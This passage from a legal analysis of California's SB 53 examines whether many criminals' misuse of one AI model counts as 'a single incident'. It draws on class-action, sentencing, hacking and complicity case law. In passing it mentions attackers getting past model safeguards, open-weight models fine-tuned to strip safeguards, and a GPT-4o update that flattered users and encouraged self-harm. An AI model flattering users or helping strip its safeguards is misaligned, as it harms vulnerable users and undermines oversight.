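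The changes of wording weaken the shared-cause reading, but less than they weaken the release reading. "Scheme" and "course of conduct" describe what people do, not a defect in a safeguard, so removing them does not directly reject the idea that such a defect is the incident. Still, the changes overall moved toward less aggregation, and SB 1047's "multiple related incidents" would have suited the shared-cause reading much better than anything that SB 53 kept.

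### Did lawmakers mean to exclude aggregation?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53 again on September 11 and listed the ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The list includes a higher revenue requirement for large developers, a lower maximum penalty and the removal of independent audits, but it does not mention "scheme, or course of conduct". Another legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, repeats much of the list almost word for word, so it adds no independent explanation.

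One item on the committee's list, "narrowing and refining various definitions", could cover the change. The committee gave the example of merging "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text had covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included much of the human-directed hacking that now falls outside SB 53. The committee did not single out the loss of "assist" either, although that loss greatly reduced what the law covers, so its silence about the other deleted words is poor evidence that they were unimportant.

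The merger of the two definitions does not by itself explain the deletion. The drafters had to rewrite the end of the sentence, but they could have written "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a frontier model" and continued with the list. They may have thought the extra words redundant. That would be a little odd, since few people would call a fraudulent scheme that lasts for years an incident.

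The committee also gave members little reason to notice the requirement. Its September synopsis describes catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage" and does not mention incidents. The July synopsis is similar but sets the threshold at 100 deaths. The full definition appears later in each analysis, but a member who read only the opening could have voted for SB 53 without knowing that it restricted how harm could be added up. The September amendments were published only late the previous week, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

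The drafts are better evidence of what the words mean than of what most legislators wanted. That difference may not matter to a court, because legislators vote on the text of a bill, not a summary of it. If it does matter, the court will find that someone narrowed the wording during negotiations with opponents, which is consistent with an intention to exclude aggregation. But it will find no record in these analyses of anyone discussing unrelated attackers.

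SB 1047 deserves less weight than the July draft because it never became law and, unlike SB 53, could have stopped a release rather than only requiring the developer to report on it. The parts of Newsom's veto message that the committee quoted in July 2025 concern the need for evidence about AI systems and their capabilities. They contain no objection to adding harms together, so they don't explain why SB 53 took a different approach.

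The vetoed bill restricted releases and allowed more aggregation, while SB 53 mostly requires transparency and allows less. The bill with heavier duties therefore had the broader definition of harm, which may be surprising because a mistake under it would burden developers more. Perhaps the sponsors wanted a smaller law in every respect after the veto. The committee did call SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", though it was comparing the bills as a whole.

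New York and Illinois adopted California's wording, so their laws do not show that three legislatures independently decided against aggregation. The federal FRONTIER bill is slightly better evidence of such a decision. Its drafters rewrote parts of the list of covered conduct but kept "single incident", so they had evidently read the definition closely. However, Congress has not passed the bill.

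### The missing comma

All of this assumes that the single-incident requirement applies to deaths and injuries as well as to property damage. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has no comma before "arising", which leaves some room for doubt.

Lawyers have a rule of thumb that a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it, unless the punctuation or the sense suggests otherwise. If a court followed that rule here, the 80 people injured in the chemical attacks would be enough to pass the threshold, and nobody would need to decide whether twenty unrelated attackers had caused one incident or twenty. The thefts would be no closer to qualifying, because they harmed only property.

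Summaries of the law already differ on which harms must occur in a single incident. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts a comma before "in a single incident", which makes the condition apply to both casualties and monetary damage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* puts its comma between the casualties and the monetary damage, so the condition seems to apply only to the monetary damage. A court would give little weight to the punctuation of either summary.

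The meaning of the sentence is a much better guide, and it defeats the narrow reading, because the list of covered conduct belongs to the same phrase. If the phrase applied only to property, then murder, assault and help with a nuclear weapon, which are all on the list, would matter only when they led to more than $1 billion of property damage, and a legislature is unlikely to have meant that.

The grammar doesn't allow a compromise in which the list applies to both kinds of harm and the word "single" applies only to property, although that reading would avoid these results. The list describes what a model does in the incident. If the list applies to deaths, they must also arise from an incident, and the only incident in the sentence is a single one.

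The July draft supports the same conclusion. It also had no comma before "arising", and its phrase ended with "involving a dangerous capability". On the narrow reading, the bill would have counted more than 100 deaths even if no dangerous capability was involved, although dangerous AI capabilities were the bill's subject. The ambiguity is therefore at least as old as that draft, and there is no sign that the drafters introduced it to count deaths more broadly.

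The FRONTIER bill's drafters may have added the comma before "arising" because California's version means something else, but it is at least as likely that they were fixing a sentence that people could misread. Either way, a comma in a pending federal bill cannot change what a California statute meant in 2025. The argument about casualties would matter little in practice, though, if Congress passed the bill and it displaced the state definitions.

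## How have similar words been read in other laws?

The drafting history suggests that "single incident" is a narrow phrase but doesn't show how narrow. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and no court is known to have applied the phrase to AI. The first judge to do so will probably look at how courts have counted events under other laws. The best-known rulings come from federal courts interpreting federal statutes, so a California court could learn from them but would not have to follow them. Most of these rulings support counting the 400 thieves separately, though none involved criminals misusing a product that someone else supplied.

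### "An event or occurrence"

The closest rulings concern the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 (CAFA), which lets defendants move many large lawsuits from state to federal court. These include "mass actions", in which 100 or more people seek a joint trial of their claims for money. The act makes an exception if all the claims "arise from an event or occurrence" in the state where the plaintiffs sued, and if the injuries happened there or in neighboring states. Plaintiffs who want to stay in state court therefore often argue that their claims all arose from one event. CAFA doesn't define "event", just as SB 53 doesn't define "incident". The appeals courts agree that "an event" means a single event, but they disagree about how much a single event can include.

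The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read the exception narrowly in *Nevada v. Bank of America Corp.* (Wardlaw, 2012). Nevada's attorney general had accused the bank of misleading homeowners who asked for easier mortgage terms. According to the complaint, the bank missed the dates it had promised for decisions, sent foreclosure notices while requests were pending, and broke promises to make trial arrangements permanent. The trial court thought the exception applied because the conduct and the injuries were all in Nevada. The appeals court held that the exception requires every claim to come from one event, such as an environmental accident, and that Nevada had alleged "widespread fraud in thousands of borrower interactions".

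If the same reasoning applied to SB 53, it would be hard to combine the thefts into one incident. The bank was one company, and the state described its conduct as a pattern, yet the court still found thousands of separate dealings. The 400 thieves have much less in common. A supporter of the release reading could reply that the bank should be compared to the AI company, not the thieves, and that the AI company made only one decision, while the bank made thousands of misleading statements. That difference is real, but the bank's statements may well have followed from a few company policies, and the court did not consider whether such a policy could be the event.

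A year later the Third Circuit took a broader view. More than 500 people had sued the owner of a former alumina refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands. They alleged that wind and erosion had spread toxic red mud from open piles at the site onto their homes and into their drinking water. The owner argued that the exception requires a single incident and that the complaint described many incidents over many years.

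In *Abraham v. St. Croix Renaissance Group, L.L.L.P.* (2013), Judge Smith held that the emissions in that case were one event. An event can consist of circumstances that "share some commonality and persist over a period of time". Smith endorsed the trial court's example of the Civil War, which people call an event although it lasted four years and included many battles.

This is the best precedent for the release reading. A model that a company keeps online for six months is a continuing source of harm, much as the piles of mud were, and the company could have contained it. Two details of the opinion also help:

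- The site gave off asbestos as well as red mud, and Smith treated both as part of one event because they came from the owner's neglect of the same site. By that logic, it would not matter that the thieves got past the model's safeguards in different ways.
- The trial court had said that a continuing release of toxic substances is one event if no "superseding occurrence" breaks the chain of causation. A thief's decision to steal might be such an occurrence, but Smith declined to adopt this condition because Congress had not used the term.

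However, in Smith, the court combined the emissions partly because it could not identify "separate and discrete incidents". No one chooses when wind blows mud off a pile, and nobody can tell which gust contaminated which water tank. The 2,000 thefts can be told apart, because each has a victim, a date, an amount and a thief who chose to commit it.

The wording of SB 53 may also be narrower. It uses "single incident", the phrase the refinery's owner used to mean something short and distinct. The owner lost because Congress had written "event or occurrence", which Smith thought could cover more. This is only a modest point against the release reading, because one of the dictionaries Smith consulted defines an occurrence as "an event or incident".

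The Fifth Circuit also accepted that an event can take years, but its reasoning is less helpful to anyone who wants to combine the thefts. In *Rainbow Gun Club, Incorporated v. Denbury Onshore, L.L.C.*, 167 people, trusts and associations in Louisiana, who had leased oil and gas rights to several energy companies, alleged that careless drilling had let water into the gas reservoir and ruined the well. The companies argued that the five negligent acts listed in the complaint, including bad cementing and a failure to respond to pressure changes, were five events. Judge Jolly (2014) held that the acts were only causes, and that the event was the failure of the well. Both sides accepted that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was one event, although it too resulted from many negligent acts.

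Under Jolly's test, a pattern of conduct can be one event if it leads to "a single focused event" on which the claim of liability rests. The thefts are the reverse case, because one release led to 2,000 losses. Jolly also distinguishes an event from the acts that lead up to it, which counts against treating the release as the event. The release looks more like one of those earlier acts, because it made the thefts possible but nobody lost money until a theft took place.

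The shared-cause reading does slightly better under this test. Several mistakes in training and testing a model could together produce one weakness in its safeguards, much as several drilling mistakes ruined one well. But the landowners lost income because the well failed, without any further wrongdoing, whereas a bank loses nothing until somebody exploits the weakness.

Jolly also relied on CAFA's drafting history. An earlier version of the exception covered only a "single sudden accident". Congress replaced this with broader words, so Jolly concluded that the event need not happen at one moment. The drafters of SB 53 instead narrowed their text, removing "scheme, or course of conduct" and keeping "single incident", so the same reasoning would hurt the case for aggregation in California.

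In *Jocelyn Allen v. the Boeing Company* (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected the Third Circuit's earlier definition, with Judge Rawlinson dissenting in part. Property owners near a Boeing plant in Auburn, Washington, blamed the company for decades of groundwater pollution and its contractor, Landau Associates, for more than ten years of negligent cleanup. The majority held that an event is "a singular happening", so an accident at a refinery would qualify but years of steady pollution would not. It added that the claims would fail even Jolly's test, because the two companies had done at least two separate things. If two companies' handling of the same pollution is more than one event, thefts by 400 strangers from different victims are very unlikely to count as one.

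Some of the majority's reasons don't apply to SB 53. The majority read the exception narrowly partly because courts read exceptions to federal jurisdiction under CAFA that way, and partly because a broad reading would have made a neighboring exception redundant. Rawlinson thought the pollution was more like the red mud on St. Croix than the Nevada mortgages, and noted that Nevada had never argued for the exception in its own case. But even Rawlinson found it understandable that the court had treated the mortgage dealings as separate, since each loan depended on the borrower's circumstances. Each theft likewise depends on the victim's defenses and the thief's plans.

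The Supreme Court declined to review the St. Croix ruling in January 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *St. Croix Renaissance Group, L.L.L.P. v. Abraham*, so it did not settle the disagreement through that case.

The Senate committee wrote in its report on CAFA, "The sale of a product to different people does not qualify as an event." This example is closer to AI than the facts of any of the appeals court cases. In *Dunn v. Endoscopy Center of Southern Nevada, LLC et al* (2011), the District of Nevada relied on this sentence and on the singular wording of "an event". If releasing a model is like selling a product, the committee's view contradicts the release reading.

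The comparison works best for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because it gives up control of the copies much as a seller does. By contrast, a company that runs the model as a service is involved in every use and can cut a customer off. The committee's view is also weak authority. Because the Senate report came out ten days after CAFA became law, Smith doubted it would help at all, and Jolly considered it but noted its shortcomings. The committee was explaining which cases belong in state court, and one of its concerns was that product injuries would be spread over several states.

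### Ten burglaries on one occasion

In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), a criminal case, the Supreme Court explained more fully what joins separate acts. In 1997 William Dale Wooden and three others broke into a storage building in Dalton, Georgia. They smashed through the interior walls between units and stole from ten of them, and Wooden pleaded guilty to ten burglaries. Years later, police found guns in his home. People with felony records may not have guns, and federal law sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for this offense if the person has three earlier convictions for certain felonies committed "on occasions different from one another". The lower courts counted ten occasions because each burglary ended before the next began, but all nine justices agreed that there had been only one.

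Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, reasoned that an occasion is an event or episode and can include several acts at different times. A wedding may include a ceremony, a dinner and dancing. A bar fight is one occasion even if somebody punches three people in turn. To decide whether crimes belong to one occasion, a court should consider:

- Timing: crimes close together, in an uninterrupted course of conduct, often belong to one occasion, while long gaps or significant events in between tend to separate them.
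- Location: the farther apart the crimes are, the less likely they are to be parts of the same event.
- Character and relationship: crimes are more likely to form one occasion if they are similar or intertwined, for example because they have a common scheme or purpose.

These factors strongly favor the per-attacker reading. The 2,000 thefts took place over six months, or about 11 a day. Many must have happened on the same day, but unrelated people committed them against different victims. Kagan noted that courts have nearly always treated crimes as separate when they were committed a day or more apart, or at a significant distance. On that approach, even one attacker's repeated thefts would often count as several incidents.

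Similarity is the only factor that supports the other readings. All the thieves used the same model, and 250 of them used the same trick to get past its safeguards. But using the same trick is different from having a common scheme. One stranger's theft also did nothing to help another's, whereas each wall Wooden broke gave access to the next unit. The thefts don't seem to have shared a location just because all the agents ran on the company's servers, any more than every telephone fraud happens at the telephone exchange.

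*Wooden* is a limited guide to SB 53. The sentencing law is about one person's criminal record, so the justices had no reason to ask whether unrelated people's crimes could share an occasion. Kagan also allowed judges to consider the law's purpose in hard cases. The sentencing law was meant to identify career criminals, and a person who has burgled one building on one night isn't a career criminal. SB 53 is meant to make developers assess and disclose large-scale dangers, so a court that gave weight to its purpose might be more willing to add harms together, though it would still have to explain why the law includes the word "single".

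### Killings "in a single incident"

Congress has used California's exact phrase in a law on violent crime. The law lets the U.S. attorney general help state and local authorities investigate "mass killings", which it defines as "3 or more killings in a single incident". The law does not define "incident" either.

Another federal law, *Investigation of Serial Killings*, covers three or more killings with common features suggesting that the same person or people committed them. Congress therefore has a separate category for killings by the same murderer that may have happened months apart. That makes it harder to read "a single incident" as including everything one attacker does, let alone what unrelated attackers do.

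If each of the twenty chemical attackers had killed four people instead of injuring them, most people would call this twenty mass killings, not one with 80 victims. It would be just as odd to say that 400 unrelated thieves committed their thefts in a single incident. The wording favors the per-attacker reading, and perhaps an even narrower one that counts each theft separately.

The federal law on mass killings is less useful as a comparison because of its purpose. It determines when federal investigators may help, and its threshold is only three deaths, so they would rarely need to combine distant attacks to meet it. SB 53 has a much higher threshold and concerns the company that supplied the model, so there is much more reason to ask whether harms can be combined. Still, Congress had already used the same phrase for something close to a single attack, which is some reason to doubt that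 California's legislature meant something broader.

### Adding up losses from hacking

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has an explicit rule for adding up losses. Under *18 USC § 1030*, certain computer offenses carry up to five years in prison if they cause at least $5,000 of loss. The total can include losses to several people over any one-year period. In cases the federal government brings, it can also include losses from "a related course of conduct" affecting other computers.

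The 2,000 thefts can't be combined just because they all fall within one year. The losses must come from the offense or related conduct, so a prosecutor could add up the losses of one thief's victims but could hardly charge that thief with thefts committed by 399 strangers. If SB 53 worked the same way, it would follow the more generous form of the per-attacker reading, which groups all of one attacker's thefts together.

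Courts have disagreed about how much the law's singular wording matters. Internet Library, a site on internet law, describes a case against the company Avenue A for reading cookies, small files that websites store on people's computers. Because an earlier version of the law referred to an "impairment" in the singular, the court let the plaintiffs add up damage over time and across computers, but not "across separate acts". Each time Avenue A read one person's cookie was a separate act, and none caused $5,000 of damage.

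The Ninth Circuit was more generous in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com*, summarized by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2004). Getloaded had repeatedly entered restricted parts of Creative's website, looked at its source code and obtained confidential customer information. It argued that no single intrusion had cost $5,000. The court rejected the argument because the $5,000 minimum applies to losses over a year, and several intrusions can cause "a single impairment".

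A supporter of aggregation can fairly cite this ruling as evidence that a singular noun does not always prevent a court from adding harms together. But the intruder and the victim were the same each time, and the statute had a rule on annual losses, which SB 53 lacks. In the AI example, the ruling might help to combine one thief's repeated attacks on one bank, but it would not support adding the attacks by the other 399 thieves.

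### Place, time and actor

When courts had to decide whether there was one event or several, having the same place and the same actor seems to have mattered more than how long the conduct lasted.

| Dispute | Common place? | Common actor? | Duration | One event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada mortgages | No, borrowers across the state | Yes | Ongoing | No |
| St. Croix red mud | Yes | Yes | About ten years | Yes |
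| Louisiana gas well | Yes | Yes, companies working on one well | 2003 to 2008 | Yes |
| Boeing pollution | Yes | No, two companies with separate roles | More than 40 years | No |
| Georgia burglaries | Yes | Yes, one group | One night | Yes |

Five disputes are a small sample, and the courts applied different tests. The Ninth Circuit would probably have rejected the Boeing plaintiffs' argument even if they had sued only Boeing. But each time a court found one event, the conduct had a common place and a common actor. The thefts have neither, and were spread over six months.

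The release reading avoids this difficulty only if incidents are counted by the conduct of the AI company, which is one actor and made one decision, rather than by the conduct of the thieves. None of these courts had to decide whether to count by a supplier's conduct. Rulings on when suppliers are responsible for their customers' crimes are more relevant to that question.

### Oil spills with the same origin

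The Oil Pollution Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, defines an incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin" that results in a discharge of oil or a substantial threat of one. The occurrences may involve several ships or facilities, and they need not share a place or actor. If SB 53 had a similar definition, 2,000 thefts in different places by thieves who did not know one another could be one incident.

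The total would exceed the threshold if the company's release of the model or the weakness that 250 attackers exploited counted as the origin, but not if each thief's decision to steal did.

The release could be treated as the origin of the thefts, but that explains little, because every lawful use of the model has the same origin. The weakness explains why the safeguards failed to stop this group of thefts. The oil definition therefore fits the shared-cause reading best, as do some European and American securities rules on recurring cyber incidents. The comparison is still imperfect, because one collision or broken pipe can cause a series of oil discharges without any further decision by anyone, while each theft requires someone to decide to commit it.

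The Oil Pollution Act's definition shows that a legislature can use "incident" for a whole series of events. But Congress had to write the series into the definition, and it did not put "single" in front of "incident". California's drafters had used "series" in SB 1047 and left it out of SB 53. The Oil Pollution Act is therefore more useful as a model for amending SB 53 than as evidence of what it means now.

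## What is the case for treating the release as the incident?

None of those comparisons comes from a law that regulates a supplier because of what strangers do with its product. SB 53 is such a law, so it is reasonable to ask whether a court should count incidents by what the developer did. The statute's wording supports that way of counting more than the precedents do.

### The developer's deployment

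The statute defines catastrophic risk in terms of what the developer's own activities, including deployment, will contribute to. Other parts of the statute also apply to each release. The text passed by the California Legislature requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, and to publish summaries of those assessments by the time it releases a new model. If a company has to judge the danger when it decides on a release, it is natural to consider everything that the release will lead to.

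The legislature's findings at the start of the act also support treating the release as the incident. They tie public safety to developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the scale of the risk from a release would ordinarily mean the total risk.

However, the definition mentions deployment and the incident separately. Deployment contributes to the harm, and the harm arises from the incident. If the release were the incident, the company's deployment would contribute to harm arising from its own deployment, which is circular. The incident must also involve "a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, but releasing a model is something a company does.

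SB 53 requires developers to give the model's release date in a report published at launch, and "the date of the critical safety incident" in a later report to the state. The later report is due within 15 days of discovering the incident. That deadline would make little sense if the incident were the release, because a developer already knows when it released its own model.

A more careful version of the release reading avoids most of these problems. It treats the six months of stealing as the incident and the release only as the link between the thefts. The wording of the autonomy limb gives this version some support, because the actor in that limb is the model, not the people who gave it a goal. The same model committed all 2,000 thefts, so they have the common actor that was missing from the comparison with red mud and a ruined gas well.

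But a common actor isn't enough to make several acts one incident. Under the approach in *Wooden*, a burglar who breaks into a different building every night for six months has committed burglaries on many occasions. Thefts that a model commits against unrelated victims for unrelated users are much like those burglaries. If a common model were enough, every theft it ever committed would belong to the same incident, and the word "single" would exclude very little.

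### Frauds worth a billion dollars

The autonomy limb covers theft, "including theft by false pretense". Theft seldom kills or injures anyone, so it will nearly always have to meet the property threshold, and very few frauds take more than $1 billion from one victim. Extortion has a similar problem. Courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, and the words about false pretense have almost none unless all the frauds that a release makes possible count together, in which case they cover something that could plausibly happen.

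This is a good argument against counting each theft separately, but it doesn't show that the release is the incident. One user could have a model run a single campaign against two million people, with the same fake investment and the same accounts for collecting the money. If each victim lost a little over $500, the total would be enough. Because one person would have planned the whole campaign, it could count as one incident under the per-attacker reading, without combining thefts by unrelated people.

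Such a campaign would have to be much larger than any Anthropic has described. The studio behind the fake dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. At that pace it would need about three years to reach two million, and most of them would probably pay little or nothing. But a larger operator could run many more characters at once, and SB 53 covers foreseeable risks as well as past losses. Other kinds of theft could also be faster, since an agent that broke into a large cryptocurrency exchange might take more than $1 billion in one operation.

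The words about false pretense may be there simply to clarify that getting money by lying counts as theft, since "including" often introduces a clarification. They do that even if no fraud ever reaches the threshold.

### Stolen weights

SB 53 already treats an earlier event as an incident even when other people cause the harm later. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a hacker copies a company's unreleased weights in January and sells them to the twenty chemical attackers, who injure 80 people over the following year. The copying in January is one critical safety incident and the injuries are its results, even though each attacker decided separately to attack.

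If stealing a model's weights counts as an incident, it is hard to see why publishing them should not. Attackers could do the same things with the files if the company released them itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published ones. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, whereas several large companies had published weights that year. It would be odd for the law to recognize theft as an incident but not publication, even though publication is the one known to have happened.

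The best counterargument is that the legislature wrote a rule for stolen weights but not for a lawful release. Both can give criminals access to a model, and the drafters clearly had release in mind, because they defined "deploy" to include letting other people copy a model. When a list includes only one of two such similar events, lawyers usually infer that the drafters left the other out deliberately.

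For a lawful release, the relevant item on the list is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A court that took the structure of the list seriously would therefore treat the harm as the incident, not the release that made it possible.

The rule on stolen weights is also of limited help in counting incidents. It applies only to death and bodily injury, so it would not cover the 2,000 financial thefts even if every thief used stolen weights. The rule shows that California's drafters were willing to call an upstream event an incident, but it requires only one injury and does not use the word "single".

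### One decision and 2,000 thefts

Only the company could have prevented every theft with one decision. Each thief could have prevented five on average by not stealing, and a victim with better defenses could have prevented perhaps one. This argument relies more on the law's purpose than on its wording. If SB 53 is meant to make developers think before they release a model, it seems sensible to measure the harm by how much a different release decision could have prevented.

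The decision to release a model matters most when a company publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outside testing found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose published weights users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

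A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit how much anyone uses it, improve the safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Websites can remove a published model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined criminal can still find a copy elsewhere.

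Publishing the weights also makes it harder to know how many attackers there were. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers can no longer trace particular misuse to its source. An investigator might establish that the same model was used in 2,000 thefts without learning whether 40 people were responsible or 400. The release reading would work without that number, but the per-attacker reading might not. This is a practical advantage of the release reading, but the difficulty of counting attackers is not evidence that the legislature chose to count something else.

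Some critics doubt that developers are in the best position to prevent misuse. Martin Ebers, a law professor, criticized the original RAISE Act on this ground in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* He argued that the people who fine-tune a model, build it into products or use it are better placed to assess the risks of a particular use, and that they can add risks by disabling safeguards. The company could have been sure of stopping all 2,000 thefts only by never releasing the model, which would also have stopped every lawful use.

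The thefts could still be separate incidents even if the company was best placed to prevent them. A city that refused to put a traffic light at a dangerous junction might have prevented thirty crashes with one decision, but they were still thirty separate crashes.

The argument also has different strengths and weaknesses for the two kinds of release. Publishing a model's weights is one irreversible decision, but it is also the kind of release closest to a product sale, which the Senate committee gave as an example of something that is not one event. A company that hosts its model has more control but makes many more decisions. If the company learned of the first thefts after a month and left the model running, the later thefts resulted as much from that choice as from the original release.

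Insurance law gives more support to treating the release as the incident, because most American courts count occurrences by their cause. In *Owners Insurance v. Salmonsen*, Justice Moore (2005) held that distributing defective stucco to many buyers was one occurrence, although the policy defined an occurrence to include repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions.

### Contribution and counting

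Much of the appeal of treating the release as the incident comes from confusing the question of whether the developer contributed to each harm with the question of whether the harms are one incident.

Suppose investigators find that 400 of the 2,000 thefts, worth $400 million, would have happened in the same way without the company's model. The company did not materially contribute to those, so $1.6 billion remains, but the finding does not settle whether the remaining 1,600 thefts are one incident or 1,600. Now suppose one agent steals $1.2 billion in a night, and a second company's model had only corrected the spelling in the thief's notes. This is clearly one incident to which the second company did not materially contribute. A developer comes within the definition only if it materially contributed to the losses and those losses came from one incident.

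Two recent Supreme Court rulings show how courts treat a supplier whose customers commit many independent wrongs. Both are about aiding and abetting, which means deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued several social media companies. ISIS supporters had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and the victims alleged that the companies knew and did too little to remove those users.

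The justices unanimously ordered the suit dismissed. The law firm Akerman explains that the appeals court had focused on the companies' general help to ISIS, while the Supreme Court considered the link to the particular attack too remote. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes Justice Thomas's concern that a looser rule could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of what they sell.

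In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Justice Kagan (2025) took the same approach for another unanimous Court. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they helped dealers make illegal sales that supplied drug cartels. It objected to how the manufacturers supplied the market as a whole, including their failure to control dealers and their design and marketing of guns, but did not identify particular illegal sales that a manufacturer had assisted. Kagan accepted that a supplier can sometimes be responsible for helping with a whole category of crimes, but only if its help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Knowing that some unidentified dealers break the law did not meet that standard.

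Kagan contrasted this with a 1943 case in which a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales, did enough to make it an accomplice. It sold a small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times the amount an average doctor needed. It also offered special discounts on the largest orders and pressed the doctor to buy, even after the authorities had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

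The company in the AI example is much more like Twitter than the pharmacy. It offered the thieves the same service as everyone else and tried to stop them from misusing it. Under these rulings, it would almost certainly not be an accomplice to their thefts. But SB 53 requires only a material contribution, not an intention to help a criminal, so the company could still fall within the definition.

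The two rulings are more useful to the company on how to count incidents, though only indirectly. Kagan described Mexico's complaint as a general accusation about "a host of firearms sales", so the sales remained separate even though the complaint covered how the manufacturers supplied the whole market. If Mexico had proved systemic help, the manufacturers would have been accomplices to many illegal sales, not one large one. Likewise, a developer's decision can contribute to 2,000 thefts without making them a single theft or incident. But neither ruling depended on the number of wrongs, so neither prevents a statute from counting them as one.

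### Where does one release end?

A court that accepted the release reading would still have to decide what counts as one release. This is easy in the example because the company offers one unchanged model through one service for six months. AI companies rarely leave a model unchanged for that long, and many offer the same model in several forms.

It is more sensible to treat deployment as the model's launch than as each customer getting access, because a developer must publish a report before or when "deploying a new frontier model" and could hardly do so for every customer. The definition of "deploy" is a poor guide here. It covers making a model available to "a third party", so a literal reader could find a new deployment each time a customer gets access. The 400 thieves would then account for 400 deployments, and treating the release as the incident would give the same number of incidents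 as counting by attacker.

The same rule applies to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that a major update counts as a new release. The timing of updates could then determine whether the thefts pass the threshold.

| Versions over the six months | Losses through each version | Does any release pass $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no major update | $2 billion | Yes |
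| Two, with most losses before the update | $1.1 billion, then $900 million | Only the first |
| Six, with equal losses each month | About $333 million | No |

A company that released a new version each month could therefore stay below the threshold without preventing any thefts. It would also influence where one release ends, because SB 53 lets large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report. A court could prevent this by treating all versions as one release, but the total would then keep growing for years, even if the company had replaced every safeguard that the first thieves got past.

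Future models may not have clear versions. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss models that might keep learning after release, systems that combine several models with other software, and a hypothetical developer who uses one model to discover the design for its successor. They raise these cases to criticize laws that define their scope by computing power, but the cases also make it hard to treat each release as a single incident. If the successor could not have existed without the first model, the first release arguably made the successor's misuse possible too.

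Releases are also hard to count when a company offers one model in several forms, even without an update. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8. It also offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers under the name Claude Mythos 5. If criminals misused both, their thefts would involve one underlying model but two decisions about whom to trust with it. Counted by decision, these are probably two releases, though Anthropic announced them together. A criminal using Fable 5 might also have received the harmful answer from Opus 4.8, which belongs to an earlier release.

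A further problem with published weights is that other people can change the model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Suppose someone does this to the company's model and publishes the result, and thieves using the altered version cause half of the $2 billion in losses. The release reading seems to count all the thefts as one incident, because the original release made them all possible. But the person who removed the safeguards also chose to release a model, and some of the thefts might have failed without that second release. If the second release counts as a separate incident, each incident accounts for exactly $1 billion in losses and neither passes the threshold.

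## What is the case for counting each attacker separately?

A court that counts by attacker doesn't have to decide whether an altered copy of the model is still part of the same release, because the attacker is the same person either way. This is convenient, but the better arguments for the per-attacker reading come from the statute's wording and how people normally use those words.

### The word "single"

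Courts try to give each part of a statute some effect, but the word "single" seems to exclude nothing if everything that follows from releasing a model is one incident. Any damage to which the model materially contributed would then count toward the $1 billion, no matter who caused it or how long it took.

That goes slightly too far, because under the release reading "single" would still separate the harm done with different models or releases. If thieves stole $600 million with one model and another $600 million with a model the company released a year later, these would be two incidents, and neither would pass the threshold. But if the company offered one unchanged model for five years, all the harm done with it would count as one incident.

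The word "incident" also probably isn't meant to separate one release from another. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, the incident that a developer reports can concern "one or more" of its models, so one incident can involve several models. If a thief's agents stole $1.2 billion in one night, half of it through each of two models, people would call that one incident. Under the release reading, it would be two incidents of $600 million each, unless supporters of that reading made an exception.

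The word "single" makes most sense as a limit on adding incidents together. California's codes generally let a singular noun include the plural, so a court might have read "an incident" to cover several incidents combined. "A single incident" rules that out. Counting all misuse of one released model as a single incident would leave very little of that limit.

### What the model has to do

The incident must be one "involving a frontier model doing" something on the list, which seems to mean that each act of assistance or each attack is a separate incident. The model helped the twenty chemical attackers in separate conversations, and nothing it told one of them contributed to the injuries that another caused.

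But a model can do the same thing many times in one incident. An agent that empties 10,000 bank accounts overnight has committed theft 10,000 times, and few people would call that 10,000 incidents. The autonomy limb also refers to "conduct", which can include any number of acts. Taken strictly, the argument from "doing" would support counting each act as an incident, and an act is a much narrower unit than an attacker.

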